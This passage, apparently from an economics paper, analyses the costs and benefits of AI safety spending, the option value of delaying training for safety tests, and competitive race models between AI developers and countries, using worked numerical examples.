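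When safety work does improve a model, the company earns more from it, but society may not be safer. Suppose the $1 billion programme also taught the company how to build better models, so it trained two instead of one. Each would carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, bringing the total back to about 1%. A company's confidence in its own safety could also lead it to take more risks. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively. If so, Anthropic may take risks it would otherwise have avoided, which would offset some of the benefit of its safety work.

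### How much risk a dollar removes

Nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk a dollar of safety work removes. Researchers can measure how often a safeguard stops a known attack, but not how much that changes the chance of a catastrophe. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists how well safety measures work in real-world conditions as a gap in the evidence.

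Experience is unlikely to show how much a safety programme reduces the risk of catastrophe. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.5% chance would take about 4,700 training runs with the programme and another 4,700 without it.

Assumptions about how much safety spending reduces risk can therefore differ enormously. In the running example, spending $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's US GDP, about $31,000 billion, lowers it by 0.25 points. Safety work in the example is some 60,000 times as effective per dollar. The example concerns the risk from a single training run, while Jones's baseline concerns the risk from AI as a whole, but no data exist to check whether either assumption is close to the truth.

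A company can still work out how effective the programme would have to be. Assuming the run goes ahead, the $1 billion is worth spending for society if the programme removes at least 16% of the risk, and for the owners of the $200 billion company if it removes at least 81%. Experts who disagreed about whether it would remove 30% or 70% could therefore agree that the programme is worthwhile for society and that the owners, left to themselves, wouldn't pay for it.

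## The value of waiting for safety evidence

A company that doesn't know how dangerous a model will be can sometimes find out before it commits. A positive NPV shows only that training now is better than never training. Training next year, with more knowledge, may be better than either.

To see how much better, change the running example. The run is still worth $3 billion to the company if the model is safe, but there is now a 10% chance of a flaw that costs the company a further $20 billion in today's money. This loss replaces the 1% chance of $1,000 billion of harm in year 10. Training now is worth:

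0.9 × $3 billion + 0.1 × ($3 billion − $20 billion) = +$1.0 billion

A company that followed the NPV rule would go ahead. But suppose it could spend a year on a free test that always reveals the flaw. If the test finds nothing, the company trains a year late. If it finds the flaw, the company cancels the run. Waiting is worth:

0.9 × $3 billion ÷ 1.15 ≈ +$2.3 billion

Waiting is better unless it reduces the project's value by more than 57%, on top of the ordinary discount for a year's delay. A rival could cause a loss that large. If a rival's release will end the model's earnings on a fixed date, the company should wait only if the test takes less than about 17 weeks.

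The value of waiting also depends on whether the test comes before or after training. Once the company has paid for training, deploying a safe model is worth $13.0 billion. With the same 10% risk, deployment is worth $11.0 billion now and only $10.2 billion after a year's wait for the perfect test, so the company would wait no more than about 23 weeks. It has more reason to wait before training than after, but before training it can test only smaller or older models.

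### Imperfect tests

Real tests miss some dangerous models and raise false alarms about safe ones. Suppose the test flags 80% of models with the flaw and 10% of models without it. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of having the flaw, and one that fails has a 47% chance. At 47%, the run would be worth −$6.4 billion, so the company cancels it. Waiting for this test is worth about $1.8 billion, still well above the value of training now.

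| Flawed models that the test flags | Safe models that it flags | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +$2.3 billion |
| 80% | 10% | +$1.8 billion |
| 50% | 10% | +$1.4 billion |
| 25% | 10% | +$1.0 billion |
| 50% | 40% | +$0.9 billion |

A test that catches only a quarter of the flawed models is about as good as no test, because its savings barely cover the cost of the delay. The test in the last row has no value, because the company would train whatever the result. The run is worth doing as long as the chance of the flaw is below 15%, and failing this test raises that chance only from 10% to 12%.

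An imperfect test can be worth far more to society than to the company. This example uses the original 1% chance of $1,000 billion of harm, discounted at 5%. Counting all the harm, the run is worth −$3.1 billion if the company trains now and +$1.2 billion if it waits for the test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. For the owners of the $200 billion company, the test raises the run's value only from $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion. If waiting cost them more than $0.3 billion in lost sales, they would skip a test worth $4.3 billion to society.

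### Choices that a company can't undo

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying wilderness preservation. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher considered land that society could either develop now or preserve while it learned what the land was worth undisturbed. Preservation has an extra value, even for someone indifferent to risk, because society can still develop the land later but can't restore the wilderness once it has built there. Henry reached a similar result independently. Economists call the resulting bias towards caution the irreversibility effect.

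The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value and defines it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, waiting a year would be worth $0.87 billion without a test and $2.35 billion with the perfect test. The quasi-option value is the difference, $1.48 billion. The company's net gain from waiting is smaller, at $1.35 billion, because the delay itself costs $0.13 billion. Writers on investment often use "option value" to mean this net gain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two ideas are related.

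In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) applied similar reasoning to companies, arguing that a company should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Maoz traces the "bad news principle", which holds that only possible bad news gives a company a reason to wait, to the 1983 version of Bernanke's paper. Suppose a safe run is equally likely to be worth $1 billion or $5 billion, instead of a certain $3 billion. The company would train in either case, so learning which is true doesn't change its decision, and the values of acting and waiting stay at $1.0 billion and $2.3 billion. The whole benefit of waiting comes from the 10% of cases in which the company would regret having trained.

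A delay therefore has option value only if the company learns something from it, the result could change the decision, and the company couldn't simply undo the harm of acting now. If it could withdraw the model at the first sign of the flaw and lose only $1 billion in total, training now would be worth $2.6 billion, more than waiting for the perfect test. Waiting is worth more only when the bad outcome would cost the company more than about $3.5 billion.

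Safety work during a delay can also make a model less dangerous, which is valuable even if the company has already decided to go ahead. But waiting for evidence is only valuable if the company is willing to act on it. Anthropic is willing to extend its November delay, so that delay has an option value that a fixed six-week delay would not have.

Irreversibility can also be a reason not to wait. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, and customers who leave during a delay may not return. The case for waiting is strong when the harm from acting is much larger and harder to reverse than the losses from delay.

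### The investment threshold

A company often keeps getting news about prices, costs and demand, with no single test to wait for. Pindyck observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a company can't recover most of what it invests but can usually delay and learn more before it pays. McDonald and Siegel (1986) calculated how valuable a project should be before a company invests in it, and Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook made the result widely known.

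Suppose a company can pay a cost I at any time for a project worth V, and that V rises and falls unpredictably. The company plans to invest when V reaches some higher level V\*, which will give it a gain of V\* − I. A dollar received on the day V first reaches V\* is worth (V/V\*)ᵇ today, so the plan is worth:

(V\* − I) × (V/V\*)ᵇ

A higher V\* means a larger gain but a longer wait. The plan is worth most when:

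V\*/I = b/(b − 1)

The number b is the root greater than 1 of the equation:

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the project's volatility (how much its value typically moves in a year) and δ is its payout rate, the share of the project's value that the company gives up each year by waiting. With r and δ both at 4% and volatility at 20%, b is 2 and the threshold is also 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 60% volatility, b falls to about 1.19 and the threshold rises to about 6.3.

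The running example costs $10 billion and its receipts are worth $13.0 billion, a ratio of 1.3, so it falls short of both thresholds. At 20% volatility, the right to wait is worth $4.2 billion, compared with $3.0 billion from training immediately. But a payout rate of 4% is much too low for an AI model that earns for only two years. If the company would lose its best months of sales by waiting, a rate of 50% may be more realistic.

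| Volatility | Threshold with a payout rate of 4% | Threshold with a payout rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 1.17 |
| 60% | 6.3 | 1.38 |

At the higher payout rate, the run passes at 20% and 40% volatility and narrowly fails at 60%. Fast-moving competition can therefore remove most of the reason to wait for commercial news, even when the future is very uncertain.

The threshold may help explain why companies set hurdle rates so far above their cost of capital. If capital costs 4% and a project pays a steady income forever, a threshold of 2 means investing only if the return is at least 8%.

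The formula is a poor guide to safety risk because it assumes that a project's value changes in small steps that the company can watch, whereas a catastrophe may come all at once and without warning. Volatile sales make it worth waiting to learn more about demand, but a company could track its sales for years without learning whether its model is dangerous, so it needs evidence about the danger itself.

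### Learning from tests and learning from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning, and it strengthens the case for postponing development. Laboratory safety tests fit this description fairly well. But some problems appear only when people use a product, and a company that delays release learns nothing about them.

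*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) models a society that chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, wider use in the first period makes society more likely to discover the harm before the second.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, that it also does damage of 5 a year if it turns out to be harmful, and that next year counts 90% as much as this year. If society can't learn anything, it should use AI fully when the chance of harm is below 20% and not at all when it is above 20%. If society learns from use and can stop later, the cut-off rises to 32%. At a 30% chance of harm, the first year brings an expected loss of 0.5, but there is a 70% chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit worth 0.9 in the second year. The expected gain of 0.63 is larger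 than the first year's loss.

If society can't reverse its adoption, the model favours partial use. At a 15% chance of harm, the best level is about 73%, compared with full use if society can't learn. At 22% it is about 44%, compared with none. Gans compares these cases with "lab learning", in which evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology:

| How society learns | Effect on early adoption if society can reverse it | Effect on early adoption if society can't reverse it |
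|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| From laboratory tests | None | Slower for optimists, none for pessimists |

(Optimists expect AI's benefits to exceed its harms on average, and pessimists expect the opposite.)

Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. The argument for learning from use is persuasive for harms like these. Researchers might show in a laboratory that a new social media algorithm has harmless short-term effects and still miss what happens once millions of people change their behaviour in response to it.

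The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because the event that reveals the danger may be the catastrophe itself. Small releases also reveal common problems far better than rare ones. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 should appear about 100 times in a million conversations. The same release might provide no evidence about a 1% chance that the model eventually causes a disaster.

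A company can combine the two kinds of learning by releasing a model to a limited group first. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a similar approach for regulators, who would choose between immediate release and a controlled trial. After a trial, they would use the results to decide whether to release the model publicly or withdraw it. The paper finds that this approach achieves the best outcome for society, and that taxes on harm don't because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe their beliefs. The result depends on the trials being safe and revealing the relevant danger.

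### Danger that continues during a pause

The test in the example exposes nobody to danger while the company waits. In practice, models the company has already released may be dangerous too, and pausing training does nothing to stop them. State risk is danger that builds up for as long as a model is in use, while step risk is danger that comes with each advance to a stronger model. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes these terms to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and notes that Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

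Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds the two together:

Total danger = (danger per month × months spent at each level) + danger of each advance

Suppose the models in use carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month, and a company plans three advances that each carry a 1% chance. With one advance every eight months, the plan takes two years and the total risk is about 5.4%, with 2.4% from the models in use and 3% from the advances. At half the speed, the plan takes four years and the total risk rises to about 7.8%. Going slowly makes the plan more dangerous unless the company uses the extra time to make its models safer.

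A full pause suspends the danger of new advances while it lasts, but those advances are still ahead when it ends. A month of pause lowers the total danger only if:

m × A > w

In this condition, m is the share of later danger that a month of safety work removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger added by waiting a month. If m is 5%, a month's pause at the start of the two-year plan removes about 0.27 percentage points of danger and adds 0.1. Eight months before the last advance, the danger still ahead is only 1.8%, so a month's work removes 0.09 points, slightly less than the 0.1 that waiting adds.

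Early pauses are therefore worth more in this example, but the ranking could change if stronger models made safety research more productive, as Gan also finds. A company could reduce both kinds of danger by withdrawing its released models during the pause, although it would lose their revenue.

### Why models of AI reach different answers

Economists who model the best pace for AI reach answers ranging from decades of gradual adoption to pauses of a few months. They make different assumptions about how evidence arrives and how much is lost by waiting.

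Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy whose industries can switch one by one to a new technology. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Society learns only from the passage of time, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear if one is coming, and half the industries using the technology can't abandon it. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% chance falls to about 8%.

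In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption because they assume that the technology's capacity for harm grows with its productivity. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

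The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the assumption that disasters are slow to appear. If researchers could find the danger in a year of testing, there would be much less reason to wait decades. The paper's finding that private companies adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage should hold more widely. The owners in the running example would likewise skip a test that is valuable to society.

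Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends much shorter delays, because in this model people die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could cure ageing and raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch it immediately or never, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk of universal death below about 97%:

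(1 − risk) × 1,400 years > 40 years

When the initial risk is high, waiting for safety research is usually better than launching immediately, but the best delay is rarely more than a few years. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the dangerous system is built, when researchers can study it directly. In many cases the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

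One version of the model gives some idea of how much developers can learn from a rough safety test. The developers start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, so the average is 50%. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, and one with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. If safety work did nothing to improve the system between tests, a first pass would cut the average risk from 50% to about 20%, a second to 12% and a third to 9%. The early tests rule out terrible systems, but they can't easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom concludes that developers should commit to a policy that responds to the results instead of choosing a launch date in advance.

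This approach considers only the interests of people alive today. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that it leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk and that a complete judgment would need to consider other factors. If the lives of future generations count, extinction becomes far worse while the harm from a short delay hardly changes, so longer delays become easier to justify.

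Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a society that learns both from using a technology and from waiting. A company may know more about the technology and care less about its harms than the regulator does. For this case, they propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Under the model's assumptions, a company stays below the cap only because it sees value in waiting for news, and its caution never makes society worse off on average.

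Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed outcome whatever the company knows, and that it is the only such rule a regulator would never want to abandon halfway. The result supports limits that respond to evidence, but the regulator still has to work out the right speed from its own estimates of benefit and harm, which is the hardest part of the problem.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* models businesses that buy AI and risk installing a system that soon becomes outdated. It does not model catastrophe. A business can deploy now, wait, or run a small pilot that teaches it how to use AI well. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and pilots more valuable, but it doesn't change the average value of deploying now. Faster progress can make immediate deployment less attractive. In one numerical example, AI becomes 1.8 times as useful on average. A pilot is best if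 a system installed today captures only 20% of that improvement, while immediate deployment is best if it captures 80%.

AI developers face a related choice between a limited and a full release. A limited release is worth its cost only if the developer learns something that will still be useful for the later decision. A company may learn how to sell a model from a limited release, and increase its profits, without learning any more about the danger.

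Most of these models have a single decision-maker whose choices nobody else can pre-empt. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* accounts for competition simply, by subtracting a fixed cost from the value of waiting. In this section's opening example, that cost would have to exceed about $1.35 billion before the company would skip the perfect test and train immediately.

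## How competition reduces the value of waiting

A company that waits for safety evidence may lose so much business to a rival that even a perfect test isn't worth the delay. Fear of this loss leads companies to act early to stop a rival from acting first, which is called preemption. Waiting also may not protect the company, because a rival's model could cause the same catastrophe.

### Tan's preemption model

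*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025; revised May 2026) puts both problems into one model. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people do. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the players could also be companies. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

Let I be the cost of deploying, V the value of AGI if it turns out to be safe, π the chance that it is safe, and S the follower's share of the value. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are:

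Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player wants to go first if the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. When the two payoffs are set equal, the expected loss (1 − π)D is on both sides and drops out:

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

The follower avoids the cost of deploying but would still be exposed to the catastrophe, so the value at which the race triggers deployment doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.

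To show the size of the effect, we keep the running example's $10 billion cost and $1,000 billion of harm, but raise the chance of catastrophe to 10% and assume that each company would lose the full $1,000 billion. We also assume that the winner takes the whole market, so S is zero. These figures are illustrative, and all are values at the time of deployment.

| Reason to deploy | Formula when S is zero | Value needed |
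|---|---|---|
| To get ahead of the rival | I/π | $11 billion |
| Positive NPV for the company that deploys | [I + (1 − π)D]/π | $122 billion |
| Positive NPV for both companies together | [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π | $233 billion |

Tan calls the range between the first two values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth $50 billion, the leader expects to lose $65 billion and the follower $100 billion. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a company that expects its rival to deploy can expect to lose less by deploying first. Doubling the harm to $2,000 billion does not change the $11 billion trigger but raises the value needed for a positive private NPV to $233 billion, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

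These thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment. V also rises and falls at random in the model, as it does in McDonald and Siegel's investment threshold, but neither V's growth rate nor its volatility affects the results. The model therefore can't predict when companies will deploy or how much the option to wait is worth.

The comparison also holds π fixed, although the model assumes safety improves with research time τ according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ). If λ is 0.5 a year (an invented figure), π reaches 90% after 4.6 years and 95% after 6.0. Waiting the extra 1.4 years would halve each company's expected loss, saving each $50 billion, but only if both waited.

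### A rival that might hold back

The harm cancels only if the rival is certain to deploy and its model is just as dangerous. An extension that is not in Tan's paper relaxes the first condition. Suppose that a company which holds back believes its rival will deploy with probability q. Its expected loss from holding back is then q(1 − π)D, and if the winner still takes everything, the trigger becomes:

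V = [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D]/π

| Chance that the rival deploys | Value that triggers deployment |
|---|---|
| 100% | $11 billion |
| 90% | $22 billion |
| 75% | $39 billion |
| 50% | $67 billion |
| 0% | $122 billion |

If the rival is certain to hold back, this is Tan's result, and if there is no chance that it will, this is the ordinary NPV rule. Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back doubles the trigger. The extension probably still understates the case for restraint, because it assumes that a company gets nothing if neither deploys. In practice, the company could deploy a safer model later.

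The harm must also fall as heavily on the follower as on the leader, which is plausible for human extinction but not for many smaller catastrophes. If a disaster would bankrupt only the company that caused it, a company that held back would lose nothing. The owners of the $200 billion company from earlier sections would then face an expected loss of $20 billion only if they deployed, and their trigger would be $33 billion even if their rival was certain to go ahead.

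Tan argues that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity, won't slow the race because the size of the harm cancels out. This too holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival has a 50% chance of deploying, a warning shot that convinced a company the harm would be $2,000 billion rather than $1,000 billion would raise its trigger from $67 billion to $122 billion. If the warning also made the rival more cautious, the trigger would rise further.

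### Companies that think they are safer than their rivals

A company may want to go first because it believes its rival's AI would be more dangerous than its own. Tan attributes reasoning of this kind to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. When the rival is certain to deploy, the belief lowers the trigger to:

V = [I − D(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self

In the example, a company that rates its own model 90% safe and its rival's 89% safe has a trigger of zero. It believes going first would reduce the expected loss by $10 billion, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment even if the AGI earns nothing. A larger D makes this company more eager to deploy, so the people most worried about catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race.

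This result also depends on what the rival would otherwise do. If the rival has only a 50% chance of deploying, the same one-point advantage lowers the trigger from $67 billion to $61 billion. The trigger would fall to zero only if the company believed that its rival's model had a 22% chance of causing a catastrophe, more than twice the risk from its own.

Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but they can't both be right. A company that goes first because it believes it is safer should therefore have evidence about its rival's safeguards, which outsiders can rarely see. It could also reduce the danger by sharing its safety methods with the rival, since this extra reason to go first disappears when the two models are equally safe.

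### Liability and a shared prize

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. One is a private liability that falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel. The liability has to be 2D, or $2,000 billion in the example, for the race to trigger deployment only when deployment would benefit the two players jointly. Tan accepts that no company or government could post collateral for twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller liability still helps. A $200 billion liability would raise the trigger from $11 billion to $33 billion.

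The company would have to post the money before deployment, and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. This penalty can be much smaller than 2D because it is certain. Losing $200 billion for sure has the same effect on the company's decision as a 10% chance of losing $2,000 billion. But $200 billion is still the company's entire value, and the penalty works only if the certifier can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

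The other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share extreme profits from AI. In the example, a 25% share for the follower would raise the trigger to $22 billion, a 40% share to $56 billion, and a share of about 48% to $233 billion, the level at which deployment benefits both companies. With an equal split, neither company would have a reason to go first, however valuable or safe the AGI was.

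Tan treats this excess caution as a useful margin for error, but it could also leave a safe and valuable technology unused. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies sometimes enter a market too late because they would rather learn from a rival's experience than take the risk themselves. A generous share for the follower would make waiting more tempting. Enforcement is a harder problem, because Tan assumes that the first to reach AGI will dominate everyone else, and nobody could force such a winner to share.

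### Giving up safety for speed

In Tan's model the players choose when to deploy, but a company can also get ahead by cutting its safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race among n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's success. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

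If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = μ/(en)

Safety is complete if this is 1 or more. More teams, greater enmity and a smaller role for capability all make the race more dangerous. Knowledge of capabilities usually does too, as the formulas show when μ is 2:

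| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

(Chance of disaster.)

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind.

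*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so the company may as well try to win. The same reasoning produces Tan's suicide region, but in this model it applies only when the market is crowded.

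In the extension to Tan's model, a company's trigger falls as the number of rivals grows. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of deploying, the trigger is $100 billion with one rival. With four rivals, there is a 59% chance that at least one deploys, and the trigger falls to $57 billion. With ten, it falls to $23 billion. A company with many rivals can therefore feel forced to race even if it considers each one fairly cautious.

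Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of companies is below the critical number, giving them more resources can lower the risk, because they spend some of the resources on safety. Above that number, extra resources make the race more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but raise it in a concentrated one. A company that credibly commits to going slowly can also lead its rivals to slow down, which may help explain why AI companies ask for regulation that would bind the whole industry.

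### When both sides would rather hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that can develop AGI carefully or accelerate. The first to reach it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. A careful country has a chance x, below 50%, of beating one that accelerates. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances, so accelerating against a careful rival brings a gain of:

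(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Suppose that being first is worth $100 billion more than being second and that x is 20%. The first term is then $30 billion. If c is $10 billion, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. If c is $100 billion, neither wants to accelerate while the other is careful, so mutual restraint is stable.

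But mutual acceleration is also stable. If its rival accelerates, a country suffers the cost c even if it is careful, so c doesn't affect its choice and it gains $30 billion by accelerating too. Tan's result is therefore the special case of the RAND model in which the rival is certain to race. With c at $100 billion, a country should accelerate only if it thinks its rival is more than 70% likely to do so.

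Earnings before AGI arrives can also make restraint stable. Suppose each country keeps to one strategy and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Even with c at $10 billion, neither country would abandon mutual restraint if careful development earned at least $2.2 billion more per round than accelerating alone. Careful development might earn that much more if customers avoided products from a company that rushed.

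Game theorists call a game with two stable outcomes of this kind a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the AI race becomes a stag hunt when the chance of doom is high enough:

Chance of doom > W/(W + D)

W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough. A commenter objects that individual leaders may value winning very highly, because advanced AI might save them from dying of old age. If they considered winning as good as doom is bad, the chance of doom would have to be above 50%. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about a race between countries and call it a trust dilemma.

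The suicide region in the example is also a stag hunt. When AGI is worth $50 billion, a company that deploys while its rival waits loses $65 billion, so two companies that trusted each other would both wait. A company should deploy only if it believes its rival is more than 65% likely to do the same. Much of the danger therefore comes from distrust, which an agreement could reduce if each company could check that the other was keeping to it.

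Limited experimental evidence also suggests that people respond to what a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were much more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had made one in the previous round. Their own previous choice made little difference. Companies may behave differently from volunteers in a simple game, but the result is consistent with a race in which expectations about rivals affect decisions.

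### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why agreement is so hard.

In one model, two companies develop a technology until each stops for good. Development carries a growing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and the risk lasts until both have stopped. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the chance of disaster from another month of development equals the percentage it adds to later profits. For example, if a month's work raises a company's later profits by 3%, both stop by the time it carries a 3% chance of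 disaster. Competition still leads them to develop the technology further than a monopolist would.

Competing companies may keep racing until disaster strikes if they learn about a rival's decision too late, because the company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. The same can happen if each suspects that the other would never stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust a small improvement can backfire by making it more attractive to wait for the other company to stop first.

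Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases danger in an arms race, but this doesn't contradict the result above. In their model, teams learn how capable the others are and then choose once, so they can't respond to each other's choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether a rival has stopped and can stop in return.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow companies to slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a catastrophe becomes possible only when the leading company's technology gets ahead of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that developing at full speed raises a company's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances half as fast as technology can. If the hazard rate is constant once technology is ahead of safety, the model gives three cases:

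| Hazard rate when technology is ahead of safety | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 10% a year | Keeping pace, but not permanent racing |

If safety research advanced at 90% of technology's top speed, the two boundaries would fall to 1% and 2%. A greater danger makes restraint easier in this model because the leading company's own technology determines the risk, so the company can make everyone safer by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. In Tan's model, a greater danger doesn't change the trigger.

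In one of the paper's middle-range examples, a leader gains by slowing down if its rival then matches its pace. If the rival always races, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A delay by one company, such as Anthropic's in November, is therefore easier to justify commercially if competitors are likely to slow down too.

Secrecy makes such a response less reliable, because AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and a rival may not discover a broken agreement until release. With the figures above, a 15% discount rate and a hazard rate of 5.5% a year, restraint can be sustained if new models stay hidden for no more than about a year. At a hazard rate of 7% the limit is almost five years, and at 10% or more restraint is stable however long the models stay hidden.

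## Losses that are irreversible or have no finite expected value

Every calculation so far has multiplied the harm from a catastrophe by its probability and added the result to the project's other cash flows. This method fails when the harm is large enough to change how much a dollar is worth to people, because the costs and benefits of separate projects can then no longer be added together. It also fails when the harm ends all later projects or when the expected harm is infinite. These are different problems, although people often confuse them. A loss can be too large to add to other cash flows and still be finite, and it can end a company without being large for the rest of society.

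### Catastrophes too large to assess separately

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a society that faces several possible catastrophes should avert each one for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that following this rule can be a mistake even when every estimate is correct.

In their simplest example, people consume 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit in the future, but two catastrophes are certain to occur unless averted, and each would halve future consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption in both periods. Wellbeing in each period is −1/c, where c is consumption, so each further loss reduces wellbeing more than the one before.

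| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Future consumption | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would pay up to 40% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe, and each project costs 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But the best choice is to avert only one. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, and the second is then worth less to them than the further 35% it costs. They would pay at most 60% to avert both, which is less than the 80% the two separate amounts add up to.

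Other threats have the opposite effect and raise the amount people would pay to avert a catastrophe. If only one of the two catastrophes threatened, people would pay 33% to avert it. They would pay 40% if the other were also coming, because it would leave them poorer and make what remained more valuable to them. The case for preventing an AI catastrophe therefore depends on how exposed the world is to pandemics and nuclear war, and on how much it already spends to prevent them.

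Martin and Pindyck reduce the problem to a rule. If people would give up a share w of consumption to avert a catastrophe, and averting it costs a share τ, the benefit and cost in terms of wellbeing are:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

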